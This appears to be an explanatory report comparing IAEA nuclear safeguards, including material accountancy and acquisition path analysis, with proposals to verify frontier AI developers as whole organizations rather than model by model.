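# Whole-organization verification of AI developers and the nuclear model of acquisition path analysis

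## Verifying one model at a time or the whole developer

Whole-organization verification is a proposed way to check the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. An assessor would compare a company's safety commitments with everything the company does and could do, including work it has never announced. Most outside scrutiny today is narrower. An evaluator gets access to one model, tests it and reports the results.

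Nuclear inspectors faced a similar choice of scope. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states keep their promises under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), first organized its work around individual facilities and later began to plan its checks around each state as a whole. To do this, its staff use acquisition path analysis, in which they list every technically plausible way a state could obtain material for a nuclear weapon, then choose checks that would detect the steps. The question is whether verification of AI developers should likewise cover every route by which an organization could produce or release a dangerous capability, meaning an ability of an AI system that could cause severe harm, such as substantial help with mass-casualty weapons or large cyberattacks.

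### From chips to release

A frontier developer is a company or other body that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, or substantially extends them. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) set the threshold at performance no more than a year behind the state of the art, so the group changes as the technology advances. They exclude firms that only build products on other companies' models.

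To train a model, a developer buys or rents many thousands of specialized chips in data centres and gathers very large collections of text, code and images. Training is a long calculation in which the chips adjust the model's internal numbers until it predicts the data well. Those numbers are the model weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, put it at about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> for GPT-4, the OpenAI model of 2023, which is 10,000 times the figure for GPT-2. Governments have written compute thresholds into their rules because, according to Belfield, a developer can estimate compute before training, while people often learn what a model can do only after training, or even after release.

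The developer then trains the model further, on narrower data or with rewards for good answers, to teach it to follow instructions, refuse some requests and use tools. This training can also add new abilities or remove safeguards, and it may take only a small fraction of the original compute. After that, the developer may deploy the model internally, which means using it for its own work, such as writing code or running research, before or without releasing it publicly. Release can mean offering the model as an online service, where the weights stay with the company, or publishing the weights.

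Tests of public products cover only the end of this chain. Brundage and colleagues point out that a developer might keep certain dangerous systems for internal use, or give selected customers a version with fewer guardrails.

### What verification adds to a company's word

Frontier developers already publish information about their models, including "system cards" that describe capabilities, risks and test results. The people who write these documents know the systems best, but they work for a company that wants to release them, and Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early. Verification, in their definition, means confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true, such as a training compute figure. Outside testers from the British and American governments have identified safety problems before release, which the developers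 then fixed. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' Scientific Advisory Board, makes the general point that self-reporting does not replace outside verification.

Verification also matters between rivals. Two parties may both prefer mutual restraint to a race and still race, because neither can see whether the other is holding back. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 study of agreements between states, Harack, Trager and colleagues compare this to the prisoner's dilemma and argue that good verification lets parties make deals they otherwise could not. Companies that compete on speed are in much the same position.

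### Correct statements and complete ones

The IAEA distinguishes between the correctness of a declaration, meaning that what was declared is true, and its completeness, meaning that everything that should have been declared was. A check of what a company has declared can fully confirm correctness and still leave open the important question of completeness.

Suppose a developer declares a single model, Model A, with its training compute and safety test results. Auditors recalculate the compute from chip records, rerun the tests, confirm that the tested model is the one customers use, and find every statement accurate. During the same months, another team copies Model A's weights, trains them further on specialist biological data using rented chips, and keeps the result for internal research. The auditors never ask a question that would reveal this second training run, and the team may consider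 it an experiment too small to report.

Brundage and colleagues call this kind of wrong conclusion, in which an assessor judges the whole from one part, an "abstraction error". Their survey of practice at the end of 2025 suggests that the risk is common. Assessments focused on technical systems, often on models alone, and were done only once, while companies kept updating their systems without giving assessors new access. They propose auditing a company's safety and security practices as a whole, across its digital systems, computing hardware and governance.

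The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a US think tank, proposed that frontier AI laws should apply to organizations based on their own characteristics, such as spending more than a set amount on AI research each year, rather than on the features of a particular model. This would determine which companies the rules cover, but not how much of each company inspectors examine. A law could cover the right companies and still have inspectors examine only the models those companies choose to declare.

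### The nuclear model in brief

The IAEA is an international body, about a decade older than the NPT, that supports civilian nuclear technology and verifies that states do not use it to make weapons. States that joined the treaty without nuclear weapons must accept the agency's checks. Its own penalties are limited to curtailing assistance, calling for the return of materials and equipment, and suspending a member's privileges. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, does not consider these strong deterrents to a weapons programme. The agency reports serious cases to the UN General Assembly and Security Council, and governments then decide how to respond. Its verification budget for 2022 was about $150 million.

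Safeguards are the IAEA's verification measures. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a state declares its nuclear material and the facilities that hold it. Inspectors then count, weigh and sample the material and use seals and cameras to monitor it. Baker notes that even a false declaration has some value, because it commits the state to detailed lies that are easier to catch. These methods are good at checking that a declaration is correct, but they were weaker at checking that it was complete, as the discovery of Iraq's undeclared weapons programme in 1991 showed. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model for a further agreement, the additional protocol. *Reflecting on the Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol*, from VCDNP, a disarmament research centre in Vienna, describes the protocol as a voluntary instrument that gives the agency more tools to verify the absence of undeclared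 material and activity.

An acquisition path is a sequence of steps by which an actor could technically obtain what verification is meant to detect. For a state, this is highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium. In one path, the state removes used fuel from a declared reactor and extracts the plutonium at a hidden plant. In another, it mines uranium and enriches it at a secret plant, without using any declared facility. Identifying a path does not imply that the state intends to follow it, but it does affect where inspectors go. In an example from Baker, if the IAEA believes that a state has no plant for extracting plutonium, it may put less effort into plutonium in used fuel and more into enrichment plants.

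### Who has compared the two fields

Writers have compared nuclear and AI verification for several years, mostly at the level of institutions, chips or individual inspection tools. Baker's 2023 study, an early detailed treatment, briefly describes the IAEA's turn to "state-level approaches" (plans that weigh a state's wider situation) while explaining how inspections work. For AI, it instead recommends developing ways to verify chips without exposing secrets, and building an incomplete system early so that governments can strengthen it once they have the political will.

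Belfield proposed an International AI Agency that would harmonize and monitor national rules, partly because there would be fewer companies to watch than in the nuclear case. Many steps in the AI chip supply chain have one to three companies, while each controlled nuclear item has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Others have stressed the limits of such a body. Akash Wasil, in a 2024 article for Lawfare, cited the IAEA's difficulties in Iran and elsewhere as a caution. Miles Brundage favours the nuclear comparison but observed, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, that Iran was bombed even though hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main findings.

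The most direct use of the IAEA's thinking about completeness came from Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They started from the agency's split between correct and complete declarations and revised it until success on every part would logically guarantee compliance. The result has four tasks:

- confirm that declared uses of AI chips happened as described;
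- confirm that the models, data and code in those uses obey the rules;
- confirm that known groups of chips did no undeclared large-scale work;
- confirm that nobody has a large group of chips that inspectors do not know about.

Six largely independent layers of evidence, from features built into chips to whistleblowers, could serve these tasks. A violator needs to get past only one task, so Baker and colleagues reason that the chance of detection for the whole system is roughly that of its weakest part:

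P(detection) ≈ min(p<sub>1</sub>, p<sub>2</sub>, p<sub>3</sub>, p<sub>4</sub>)

With made-up detection probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, the system detects a violation about 20% of the time, and raising one of the 0.9s to 0.99 does not change that rate. The approximation assumes that the violator can identify the weakest check and has the resources to exploit it. It also does not account for small violations spread over several tasks.

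Their framework is complete for only one resource, large-scale computing, which they define as thousands of high-end chips running for months. It does not necessarily cover a company's general cybersecurity, so it might miss the theft of model weights. It also does not necessarily cover small training runs or the use of a powerful model on a few chips, and they accept that dangerous uses may not need large-scale computing. The second run at the invented developer could fall below their threshold. Even for large data centres, Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that rules on computation could not yet be verified, though five years of serious effort might change that.

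Krawec's *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (2026) is the closest work to a whole-developer analysis. Krawec takes 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate a state's nuclear programme and looks for an AI equivalent of each. Krawec rates a shared database of public information about developers as highly feasible, and a compulsory inventory of data-centre hardware as low in feasibility because no central body exists to demand it. The paper also recommends the IAEA's practice of comparing separate streams of information, which may reveal an error or omission in one of them. These tools are ways to learn about a developer, and path analysis would have to come first to establish what is worth learning.

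As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a full path analysis of an AI developer, which would break the routes to a dangerous capability into steps and assign a check to each. State-level evaluation and acquisition path analysis are already used for states and nuclear material, and outsiders already test individual AI models, though unevenly. Applying path analysis to a developer is still a proposal, and it has to deal with a basic difference between the fields. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, but AI capabilities have no physical equivalent, and checking them may require an inspector about as capable as the system under inspection.

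### Two positions

Supporters of whole-organization checks argue that partial checks leave unexamined routes open. The weakest-part reasoning supports this argument, and so does the invented audit, where the gap appeared without any deception. But the argument depends on whether those routes are usable. A route that would take a developer years and billions of dollars matters much less than one that a small team could follow in a month, so a case for wider checks needs to explain how hard each route is, as well as list the routes.

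Opponents of checking a whole organization argue that it is too costly, too intrusive or too dependent on the assessor's discretion. Brundage and colleagues, who want organization-wide audits, concede that costs rise with the level of assurance and that the two highest of their four levels are not yet feasible. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without restraint could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and concentrate power. They say that restricting verification to large-scale computing, as they propose, helps limit government overreach. The worry about discretion also arose in nuclear verification, where early safeguards treated states uniformly to avoid discrimination, according to an expert whom Baker quotes. A plan fitted to one state gives up some of that protection. Similarly, two AI companies with identical declared models could face different inspections because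 an assessor believed that one of them was capable of more, and the company under heavier inspection would want to know the grounds for that belief.

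## How nuclear safeguards counted material at each facility, and what they missed

For about two decades, the IAEA treated states alike, checking at each declared facility whether all the nuclear material the operator had declared was still there. It used nuclear material accountancy, which works much like a financial audit. This method is exact at some plants but too imprecise at others, and it cannot be applied to plants that inspectors do not know about.

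### From the operator's books to the inspector's count

Before a plant receives any nuclear material, the state sends the IAEA a description of the plant's layout, the material it will hold and how that material will move. During and after construction, inspectors walk through the building with the plans and look for features the plans omit. The IAEA also uses the description to divide the plant into one or more material balance areas. It must be possible to measure all the material that enters, leaves or is inside each area.

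The operator keeps a running account of every receipt, shipment, gain and loss in each area. About once a year, the operator cleans out the equipment as far as possible and measures the nuclear material present, which is called a physical inventory taking. The operator then compares the result with the account, and the national authority reports the figures to the IAEA.

Inspectors arrive during or soon after the inventory. They compare the plant's records with the state's reports, then choose items at random from the operator's list and count, weigh or measure them. In a guide for designers of reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from used fuel, the IAEA distinguishes three sizes of falsification. An empty container in place of a full one is a gross defect, and a hand-held radiation detector may be enough to find it. A fuel assembly with some of its pins missing is a partial defect.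 A bias defect is a very small shortfall, perhaps repeated many times as material flows through the plant, and finding it usually requires laboratory analysis of samples.

Because inspectors are absent most of the time, they leave seals on containers and cameras in storage areas. If the seals are intact and the recordings show nothing unusual, inspectors can rely on an earlier measurement instead of repeating it. The agency calls this continuity of knowledge.

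### The material balance

The comparison between the books and the physical inventory produces a single figure for each area, the material unaccounted for (MUF):

MUF = PB + X − Y − PE

PB is the physical inventory at the beginning of the period, X is everything added, Y is everything removed and PE is the physical inventory at the end. In a hypothetical example, an area starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 500 kg and ships 480 kg. According to the records, 120 kg should remain. If the operator finds only 117 kg, the MUF is 3 kg.

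At most reactors, the fuel comes in separate, identifiable assemblies, so the material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero. A nonzero figure indicates a bookkeeping mistake or a missing item. Plants that handle powders, liquids or gases normally have a nonzero MUF because nobody can measure such material perfectly, according to the IAEA's safeguards glossary. *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) lists other causes, including powder that sticks in the cracks and corners of equipment, scrap that is hard to measure, incompetence, theft and deliberate diversion by the state. Inspectors cannot tell from the MUF alone which of these is responsible.

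Errors in the four terms combine into an uncertainty for the whole balance, written σ<sub>MUF</sub>. In the 1970s, the IAEA used operating experience to set the values it expects plants to achieve. The expected standard deviation is 0.2% for uranium enrichment, 1% for plutonium reprocessing and 25% for separate stores of waste.

### Looking for 8 kg in 8,000

Inspectors want to know whether an unexplained difference could hide enough material for a bomb. The IAEA measures this in significant quantities. One significant quantity is roughly the amount of material with which the IAEA cannot rule out someone making a nuclear explosive. It is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, and both figures allow for losses during manufacture.

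The following plant is an illustration. It handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, closes its balance once a year and has a 1% measurement error. The standard deviation is therefore

σ = 0.01 × 8,000 kg = 80 kg,

or ten significant quantities.

The inspector has to decide how large a MUF should trigger an alarm. If the errors follow a normal distribution and no material is missing, the MUF will exceed 1.645σ by chance in 5% of periods. Setting the alarm there gives a 5% false-alarm rate. For a real loss to cross that line 95% of the time, it must be larger than the threshold by another 1.645σ. The smallest loss that meets both conditions is

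L = 1.645σ + 1.645σ = 3.29σ.

At this plant, L is about 263 kg, or 33 significant quantities. To detect a loss of 8 kg to the same standard, the plant would need a standard deviation of 8 ÷ 3.29, or about 2.4 kg, which is 0.03% of its yearly plutonium. Its actual standard deviation is 80 kg, more than thirty times larger. At that level, a loss of 8 kg would set off the alarm about 6% of the time, barely more often than when nothing is missing.

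The factor of 3.29 comes from the IAEA's own practice. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, recounts that the agency could not meet its goal of detecting one significant quantity at large plants, so it adopted a looser standard based on this formula. In 1990, Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology applied the formula to a plant planned at Rokkasho, Japan, that would process 800 tonnes of used fuel a year, and obtained 246 kg. Kuperman and colleagues object that the agency lowered its standard to match what its safeguards could do.

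A lower alarm threshold would catch more losses but also cause more false alarms, which interrupt production and may lead operators to ignore the system. Counting more often is another option, because less material passes through between counts. With fifty balances a year, the invented plant would handle 160 kg between counts. A 1% error would then be 1.6 kg, within the 2.4 kg limit, not including errors in measuring the material still inside the plant. Miller found that weekly inventories could reveal a sudden loss of 8 kg. But a full inventory of a large plant takes about a week, so operators would have to estimate much of the material while it was still in the pipes and tanks. A state could also remove 160 g each week, far less than the error in any one balance, and have 8 kg after fifty weeks.

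Cameras and seals partly make up for this weakness. *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), an Office of Technology Assessment study for the US Congress, concluded that judging safeguards by measurement precision alone underestimates them, although it is very hard to say by how much. It also noted that no reprocessing plant handling much more than 100 tonnes a year was then under full IAEA safeguards, so the worst figures applied to future plants.

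By 1994, a smaller plant making plutonium fuel at Tokai in Japan had about 69 kg of material unaccounted for (MUF). The operator believed that the plutonium was stuck in the equipment, but the instrument for measuring it there had an uncertainty of about 15%. Lyman explains that even if all 69 kg was there, the IAEA could not rule out with 95% confidence that 8 kg had gone elsewhere. The operator eventually shut the plant, spent $100 million on cleaning and new equipment, and announced in November 1996 that the MUF was below 10 kg.

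Accountancy has also found losses that other systems missed. In 2005, accounting staff at the Sellafield site in Britain noticed a discrepancy caused by a leak containing about 190 kg of plutonium. Several safety indicators had malfunctioned, but the leak had taken about eight months to show up in the accounts.

### The Safeguards Criteria

From the late 1980s, the IAEA used the Safeguards Criteria, a fixed list of activities for each type of facility, to decide how often inspectors should visit and how much they should check. The Criteria based the frequency of checks on how quickly a state could turn each material into metal parts for a bomb.

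| Material | Estimated time to make metal parts | Goal for detecting a sudden loss |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium | About 1 to 3 weeks | One month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used fuel | 1 to 3 months | Three months |
| Natural, depleted or low-enriched uranium | 3 to 12 months | One year |

How much inspectors checked depended on the detection probability they had to reach, which was 20% (low), 50% (medium) or 90% (high), according to the material and the purpose of the visit. For example, if a store holds 100 sealed containers with 2 kg of plutonium in each, a state must empty four to obtain 8 kg. If a measurement always exposes an empty container, inspectors must measure 6 containers at random for a 20% chance of finding at least one empty one, 16 for a 50% chance and 44 for a 90% chance.

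The criteria rested on the cautious assumption that any state might be able to turn diverted material into a weapon. According to Cooley's *Integrated Safeguards*, a 2001 paper from the IAEA's safeguards department, the three-month goal for used fuel assumed that the state had already built and tested undeclared plants to extract the plutonium and shape it. Inspectors therefore checked used fuel every three months in case such plants existed, but the criteria included few steps for finding out whether they did.

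The agency's measure of success reinforced this gap. Each facility had a two-part inspection goal, covering the quantity of material and timeliness, and inspectors met it by completing a list of activities. Missing a visit to a reactor counted against them, but failing to ask about an unfamiliar building elsewhere in the country did not, because it was not on the list. *The Evolution of Information-Driven Safeguards* (Budlong Sylvester and Pilat, 2010) describes the older system as "dictated by checklists and criteria" and argues that it is easier to fill in the blanks of an inventory than to connect scattered pieces of information. The auditors of Model A, in the invented example, were in a similar position.

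IAEA officials later made the same criticism in the *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014), which contrasted working towards detection objectives with "mechanistically carrying out safeguards activities". They had a reason to stress the faults of the old approach, because they were defending a new one to sceptical governments. The fixed list did at least protect states against unequal treatment.

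### Iraq and North Korea

In its public statement for 1990, the IAEA reported that it had found no sign of any state diverting a significant amount of safeguarded material. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors acting under a UN Security Council resolution discovered a large secret weapons programme in Iraq. Mayhew's *A Lexical History of the State-Level Concept and Issues for Today* lists the hidden work, which included enriching uranium with electromagnets, gas centrifuges, lasers and chemical processes, and separating plutonium on a laboratory scale. By one estimate, Iraq could have produced a weapon by autumn 1993. Some of the secret work took place near research sites that the IAEA already inspected.

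The 1990 statement covered only safeguarded material, so it gave no assurance about a programme like Iraq's. More precise measurements at Iraq's declared sites would probably have made little difference, because the main effort was elsewhere. In its statement for the following year, the agency acknowledged that states could break their agreements without detection, particularly at undeclared facilities.

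North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in 1992. Inspectors checked the country's first declaration, partly by taking samples at its facilities, and found signs that it had reprocessed more fuel than it had declared. American satellite images pointed to an undeclared store for reprocessing waste. The IAEA announced that it could not confirm that the declaration was correct or complete, and asked for more information and access to more sites.

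Inspection of declared sites worked better in North Korea than in Iraq. The undeclared reprocessing had left evidence that contradicted North Korea's account, so inspectors could tell that material was missing. But they needed outside information and access to undeclared sites to learn how much was missing and where it had gone.

### What the agency could check and what it did check

The IAEA had the legal authority to look for undeclared material. The standard text for comprehensive safeguards agreements, which dates from the early 1970s, gives it the right and duty to ensure that safeguards cover "all" nuclear material in "all" peaceful activities in a state. Yet for many years inspectors concentrated on what states declared, as the Director General acknowledged in the IAEA's *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2013).

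Mayhew reports two explanations for the focus on declared facilities. The first is that it was a practical choice and had little to do with the law. The second, from the safeguards specialist Valery Bytchkov, is that the safeguards agreements encouraged it. Their opening principles cover the whole state, but their detailed procedures are about individual facilities, so inspectors had a broad duty and few routine ways to carry it out. Both explanations fit the record, and under either one, inspectors had the authority to look beyond declared facilities.

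The main exception was the special inspection, which allows the IAEA to request access to a suspicious site even if the state has not declared it. Before 1992, the IAEA had formally used this power three times, always at declared locations. The state still has to agree to the visit, and if it refuses, the IAEA can turn to the Security Council.

The IAEA also needs some idea of where to look before it can request a special inspection. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that the IAEA is not an intelligence organization and depends heavily on what governments choose to share with it. The IAEA's member states had held its budget almost flat in real terms since 1985, and before Iraq they had given it neither the money nor the political support to search for hidden plants. The agency could therefore make little use of its right to check everything.

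Attitudes changed quickly after Iraq. In 1991, the IAEA's General Conference, in which all member states sit, asked the agency to check whether South Africa's declared inventory was complete. In February 1992, the agency's board of governors affirmed that comprehensive agreements apply to undeclared as well as declared material.

### Programme 93+2 and the additional protocol

In December 1993, the IAEA started Programme 93+2, a broad effort to make safeguards better at detecting undeclared activities. Its staff divided the possible improvements into two parts. Part I contained measures the agency could already take under existing agreements, including earlier design information on new plants, satellite images, and environmental sampling, in which laboratories test samples from around a site for tiny traces of nuclear material. The agency began implementing these after June 1995. Part II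 contained measures for which it might need new authority from each state.

Governments discussed a draft of the Part II measures for a year, and a committee of the board then negotiated the final text. In May 1997, the board approved it as the Model Additional Protocol. A state that adopts the protocol agrees to give the IAEA:

- information about, and access to, every stage of its nuclear industry, from uranium mines to waste;
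- access at short notice to any building on a nuclear site;
- information about nuclear research and development that does not involve nuclear material;
- information about the manufacture and export of sensitive equipment;
- permission to take environmental samples away from declared locations when the agency considers this necessary.

Many of these measures apply to places that have no nuclear material. A workshop making centrifuge parts does not appear in any material balance, but it could show that a state can build an enrichment plant.

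For a state that has not adopted the protocol, the IAEA still concludes only that declared material remained in peaceful use, because it lacks the means to give credible assurance about anything undeclared. According to Lyman, the agency's director of safeguards conceded that even with the protocol, inspectors could not be sure of finding every undeclared activity.

Specialists also disagreed about how much attention inspectors should still give to declared facilities. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that ruling out hidden facilities was probably more important than making small improvements at declared ones, but warned that diversion would become more attractive if checks at declared plants deteriorated. Lyman worried that the agency was moving toward weaker checks at those plants. He argued that if inspectors might miss a secret plant, they have more reason to make sure that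 nobody is supplying it from a declared one.

In 2001, the IAEA began using individual plans for some of the states that had adopted the protocol. The plans took some account of each state as a whole, but the Safeguards Criteria, with adjustments, still determined most of the work at declared facilities.

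## How the IAEA analyses the paths to weapons material

In *IAEA Safeguards System*, Bytchkov and Cooley date the IAEA's move away from the Safeguards Criteria to 2010. From then on, staff were to decide what they needed to detect in a particular state and then choose inspections that could detect it.

The IAEA's state-level concept is to plan and judge safeguards by considering a state's nuclear activities and capabilities as a whole, within the limits of its safeguards agreement. The plan for an individual state, called a state-level approach, is an internal document that sets out what inspectors should be able to detect there and how. By the end of 2019, the agency had written these plans for 132 of the 183 states with safeguards agreements.

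The plans are based on acquisition path analysis, and the Criteria were also based on an early form of it. But the Criteria listed only the inspection activities, not their objectives, as the IAEA acknowledged in 2014 when answering member states' questions about the new approach. An inspector could learn from them how many containers to measure, but not what kind of removal the measurement would detect. Under the state-level concept, analysts write down the objectives and look for paths across the whole country.

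### The evaluation group and its information

For every state with a safeguards agreement, the IAEA's safeguards department has a state evaluation group. A country officer leads it, and the other members are specialists, for example in the kinds of nuclear plant the state operates. The same group evaluates the information about the state, analyses the paths it could take to weapons material, writes its state-level approach and draws up each year's inspection plan.

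Most of the IAEA's information comes from states themselves and from its own inspections. In 2014, the agency said it received about 700,000 entries in accounting reports and 2,100 declarations under additional protocols each year. Staff also search scientific journals, patents, trade data and company websites, and they buy satellite images from about 20 suppliers. Other governments pass on a small amount of information, including reports of suspicious attempts to buy nuclear equipment. Some of these tips have proved accurate and others not credible, so the agency checks them before acting.

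The group then looks for contradictions. If one state reports exporting uranium, another should report receiving it. Some radiotherapy machines contain depleted uranium as shielding, so staff can compare a state's declared stock with the IAEA's directory of radiotherapy centres. A satellite image may show a building missing from the state's site map, or a journal article may describe experiments with material missing from the state's accounts. In either case, the agency asks the state to explain.

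A state with little or no nuclear material sends few reports and receives few inspections, so the IAEA group evaluating it has to rely more on public sources and on what exporters say they have sold to it.

### The catalogue of processes

To judge what a state could do, the group needs to know which processes lead to weapons material. The IAEA's physical model is a written description of the nuclear fuel cycle, the chain of industrial processes from uranium mining through reactors to the treatment of used fuel. It covers the known ways of turning uranium ore into highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium, often with several alternatives for the same step. For example, a state can enrich uranium with centrifuges, electromagnets or lasers, all of which Iraq tried.

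For each process, the model lists signs that a state may be using or developing it, such as special equipment, unusual materials or traces in the environment, and rates how strongly each sign points to the process. Tubes made to the exact dimensions of a centrifuge rotor are strong evidence of enrichment work, while an order for ordinary vacuum pumps could have many explanations.

Karen Miller of Los Alamos National Laboratory described an early software prototype that used the model to represent the fuel cycle as a directed graph, a set of points joined by one-way arrows. The points can stand for forms of nuclear material and the arrows for processes that change one form into another. An acquisition path is then any route along the arrows that ends at weapons material.

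### Which paths count as plausible

The group compares the catalogue with the state's plants, stocks of material, research and imports. It judges whether the state could carry out each step and estimates how long that would take, including the time needed to build a plant or learn a technique that the state lacks. According to Bytchkov and Cooley, the IAEA regards a path as technically plausible if it could give the state one significant quantity of weapons-usable material within five years.

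Physical limits rule out some paths. A reactor fuelled with natural uranium makes roughly one gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of heat it produces. A 1-megawatt reactor would have to run continuously for about 22 years to make 8 kg, so a path that depended on it would fail the five-year test. A 20-megawatt reactor could make the same amount in a little over a year. These figures are illustrative, and real reactors would take longer because they stop for refuelling and repairs.

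The group does not judge whether the state wants a weapon. Analysts can check what equipment and skills a state has, but a government's intentions are harder to establish and can change within months. Judging them would also be hard to reconcile with the agency's promise to treat states alike. Because the group leaves intentions out, a country with a large civilian nuclear industry may have many short paths even if no other government suspects it of anything.

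The analysis also leaves out weaponization, the work of designing and building the bomb. A path ends when the state has nuclear material in a form suitable for a weapon, such as plutonium metal, because the safeguards agreements are about nuclear material. If the agency comes across credible signs of weapons work in a state with a comprehensive agreement, it follows them up and informs its board.

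### From a path to a list of objectives

For every state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the IAEA has the same three generic objectives:

- to detect the diversion, or removal from peaceful use, of declared nuclear material at declared places;
- to detect secret production or processing of nuclear material at declared places;
- to detect undeclared nuclear material or activities anywhere in the state.

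These are too broad to guide an inspector's daily work. The group therefore sets technical objectives, which are specific detection tasks, each tied to one step on a path. They vary from state to state because the paths differ.

The IAEA's 2014 document gives the example of a state that has declared a research reactor and a conversion plant, which changes uranium from one chemical form to another. The state secretly removes uranium from the conversion plant and makes it into targets, pieces of uranium to place in the reactor. Neutrons in the reactor turn some of the uranium into plutonium. The state then takes the targets out and reprocesses them to obtain the plutonium.

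| Step | Technical objective | Generic objective it serves | Possible measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove uranium from the declared conversion plant | Detect the removal | Diversion of declared material | Check the plant's accounts; measure and sample its uranium |
| Make targets at a hidden workshop | Detect target-making | Undeclared activities in the state | Study research papers and trade data; visit suspect sites |
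| Irradiate the targets in the declared reactor | Detect misuse of the reactor | Secret production at a declared place | Inspect the reactor; use cameras; compare the building with its declared design |
| Extract the plutonium at a hidden plant | Detect undeclared reprocessing | Undeclared activities in the state | Visit sites at short notice; take environmental samples at research institutes; study the state's research |

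The first two columns follow the 2014 document. The measures for reprocessing are those the IAEA suggested in its 2013 report for a path that starts with used reactor fuel. The other measures are illustrations chosen from the tools inspectors have. The visits to suspect sites are mostly complementary access, the short-notice access a state grants under an additional protocol.

Material accountancy is the main defence only at the first step, and even there a modest loss of uranium could fall within measurement error. The state can choose where to hide the workshop and the reprocessing plant, but it has to use the reactor, and inspectors know where that is. For this path, a camera above the reactor might therefore be more useful than a more precise material balance at the conversion plant. Inspectors would find this hard to see if they looked only at the plant's accounts.

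Where a step takes place also affects which tools are useful. In another IAEA example, the state removes used fuel from a declared reactor and extracts the plutonium in a declared hot cell, a shielded room where operators handle radioactive material by remote control. Inspectors can enter the hot cell and compare it with its declared design. If the state then turns the plutonium into metal at an unknown location, inspectors have to rely on public information and, where the state has an additional protocol, on complementary access.

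### Ranking the objectives

The IAEA gives some paths, and some steps on a path, more attention than others. Bytchkov and Cooley list the considerations that groups use to rank technical objectives. One is the length of the path, since a short path leaves inspectors less time to notice and governments less time to respond. Another is the type and quantity of material, since separated plutonium is much closer to a weapon than natural uranium.

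The priorities also depend on the state's technical capabilities. Cooley and Moran, in *Assessment and Use of State-Specific Factors in the Implementation of Safeguards*, give the example of a state that could build a centrifuge plant. Centrifuges run on uranium hexafluoride gas, so the group might give high priority to detecting secret production or import of the gas. The group also considers how well the agency could detect each step, because looking for a step that leaves few traces may achieve little. Finally, it counts how many paths include each step.

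An invented state shows how these considerations interact. It has a power reactor, a research reactor and a conversion plant, but no declared enrichment or reprocessing plant. The times are also invented.

| Path | Steps | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| A | Remove used fuel from the power reactor; extract plutonium at a hidden plant | 2 years |
| B | Remove uranium from the conversion plant; make targets in secret; irradiate them in the research reactor; extract plutonium at a hidden plant | 4 years |
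| C | Remove uranium from the conversion plant; enrich it at a hidden plant | 4.5 years |
| D | Mine and convert uranium in secret; enrich it at a hidden plant | 6 years |

The group leaves out path D because it takes more than five years. Hidden reprocessing is part of both A and B, so detecting it would expose two paths, including the fastest, but a hidden plant is difficult to find. Removal of used fuel is part of only one path, but inspectors can detect it fairly reliably by counting fuel assemblies and watching them with cameras. The group would probably give both high priority. Secret target-making would rank lower, because it is part of only path B and a small workshop has few signs that inspectors could detect.

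The IAEA's 2014 list of ranking considerations has no weights, and a different group could reasonably rank these steps in another order.

### What differs from state to state

The group takes account of the particular state in several places, including the path analysis. The IAEA has limited itself to six "state-specific factors", which it describes as technical and free of political considerations.

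| Factor | Examples of what the group looks at | Where it has most effect |
|---|---|---|
| The safeguards agreement and the agency's latest conclusion | Whether an additional protocol is in force | Objectives, priorities and available measures |
| The fuel cycle and related technical capabilities | Plants, material, research, imports and exports | Path analysis and ranking |
| The technical capabilities of the national or regional nuclear accounting authority | Whether it audits plants and owns measuring equipment | Joint inspections and shared equipment |
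| The measures that the IAEA can use in the state | Whether remote monitoring or unannounced inspection is practical | Choice and frequency of measures |
| Cooperation between the state and the IAEA | Timely reports, visas, access to buildings | Amount and focus of checking |
| The IAEA's experience in the state | Unresolved discrepancies, power cuts, delayed samples | Choice of measures and evaluation of results |

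Cooperation is the most delicate of the six factors, because it could be used to reward friendly governments. Cooley and Moran argue that it does not affect the paths. A state that sends its reports late has the same reactors and skills as before, so the objectives and their priorities stay the same. The state may still receive more inspections, because inspectors need to do more work to meet those objectives.

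IAEA inspectors also have to assume that the national accounting authority would help to conceal any diversion, because it is usually part of the government. Using the authority's equipment and carrying out joint inspections with it can save the IAEA money, but the IAEA has not found a way to rely on the authority's records without weakening its own checks.

Cooley and Moran considered scoring the factors numerically and concluded that scores would not be meaningful for broad characteristics of a state, though they could be for some narrower elements. Bytchkov and Cooley report continuing doubts about whether the factors for cooperation and national authorities are objective, and about how the agency applies the factors in practice.

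### Choosing measures and planning the year

The group identifies more than one measure for each technical objective where it can, so that it can compare their costs and has an alternative if one is impractical. For instance, if a state cannot accommodate remote monitoring at a plant, the group chooses another way to reach the same objective. It can use only the measures that the state has accepted in its safeguards agreement and any additional protocol. The state-level approach can change how often inspectors use their powers and how much they check on each visit, but it gives them no new powers. The IAEA works more often or more intensively on objectives with higher priority.

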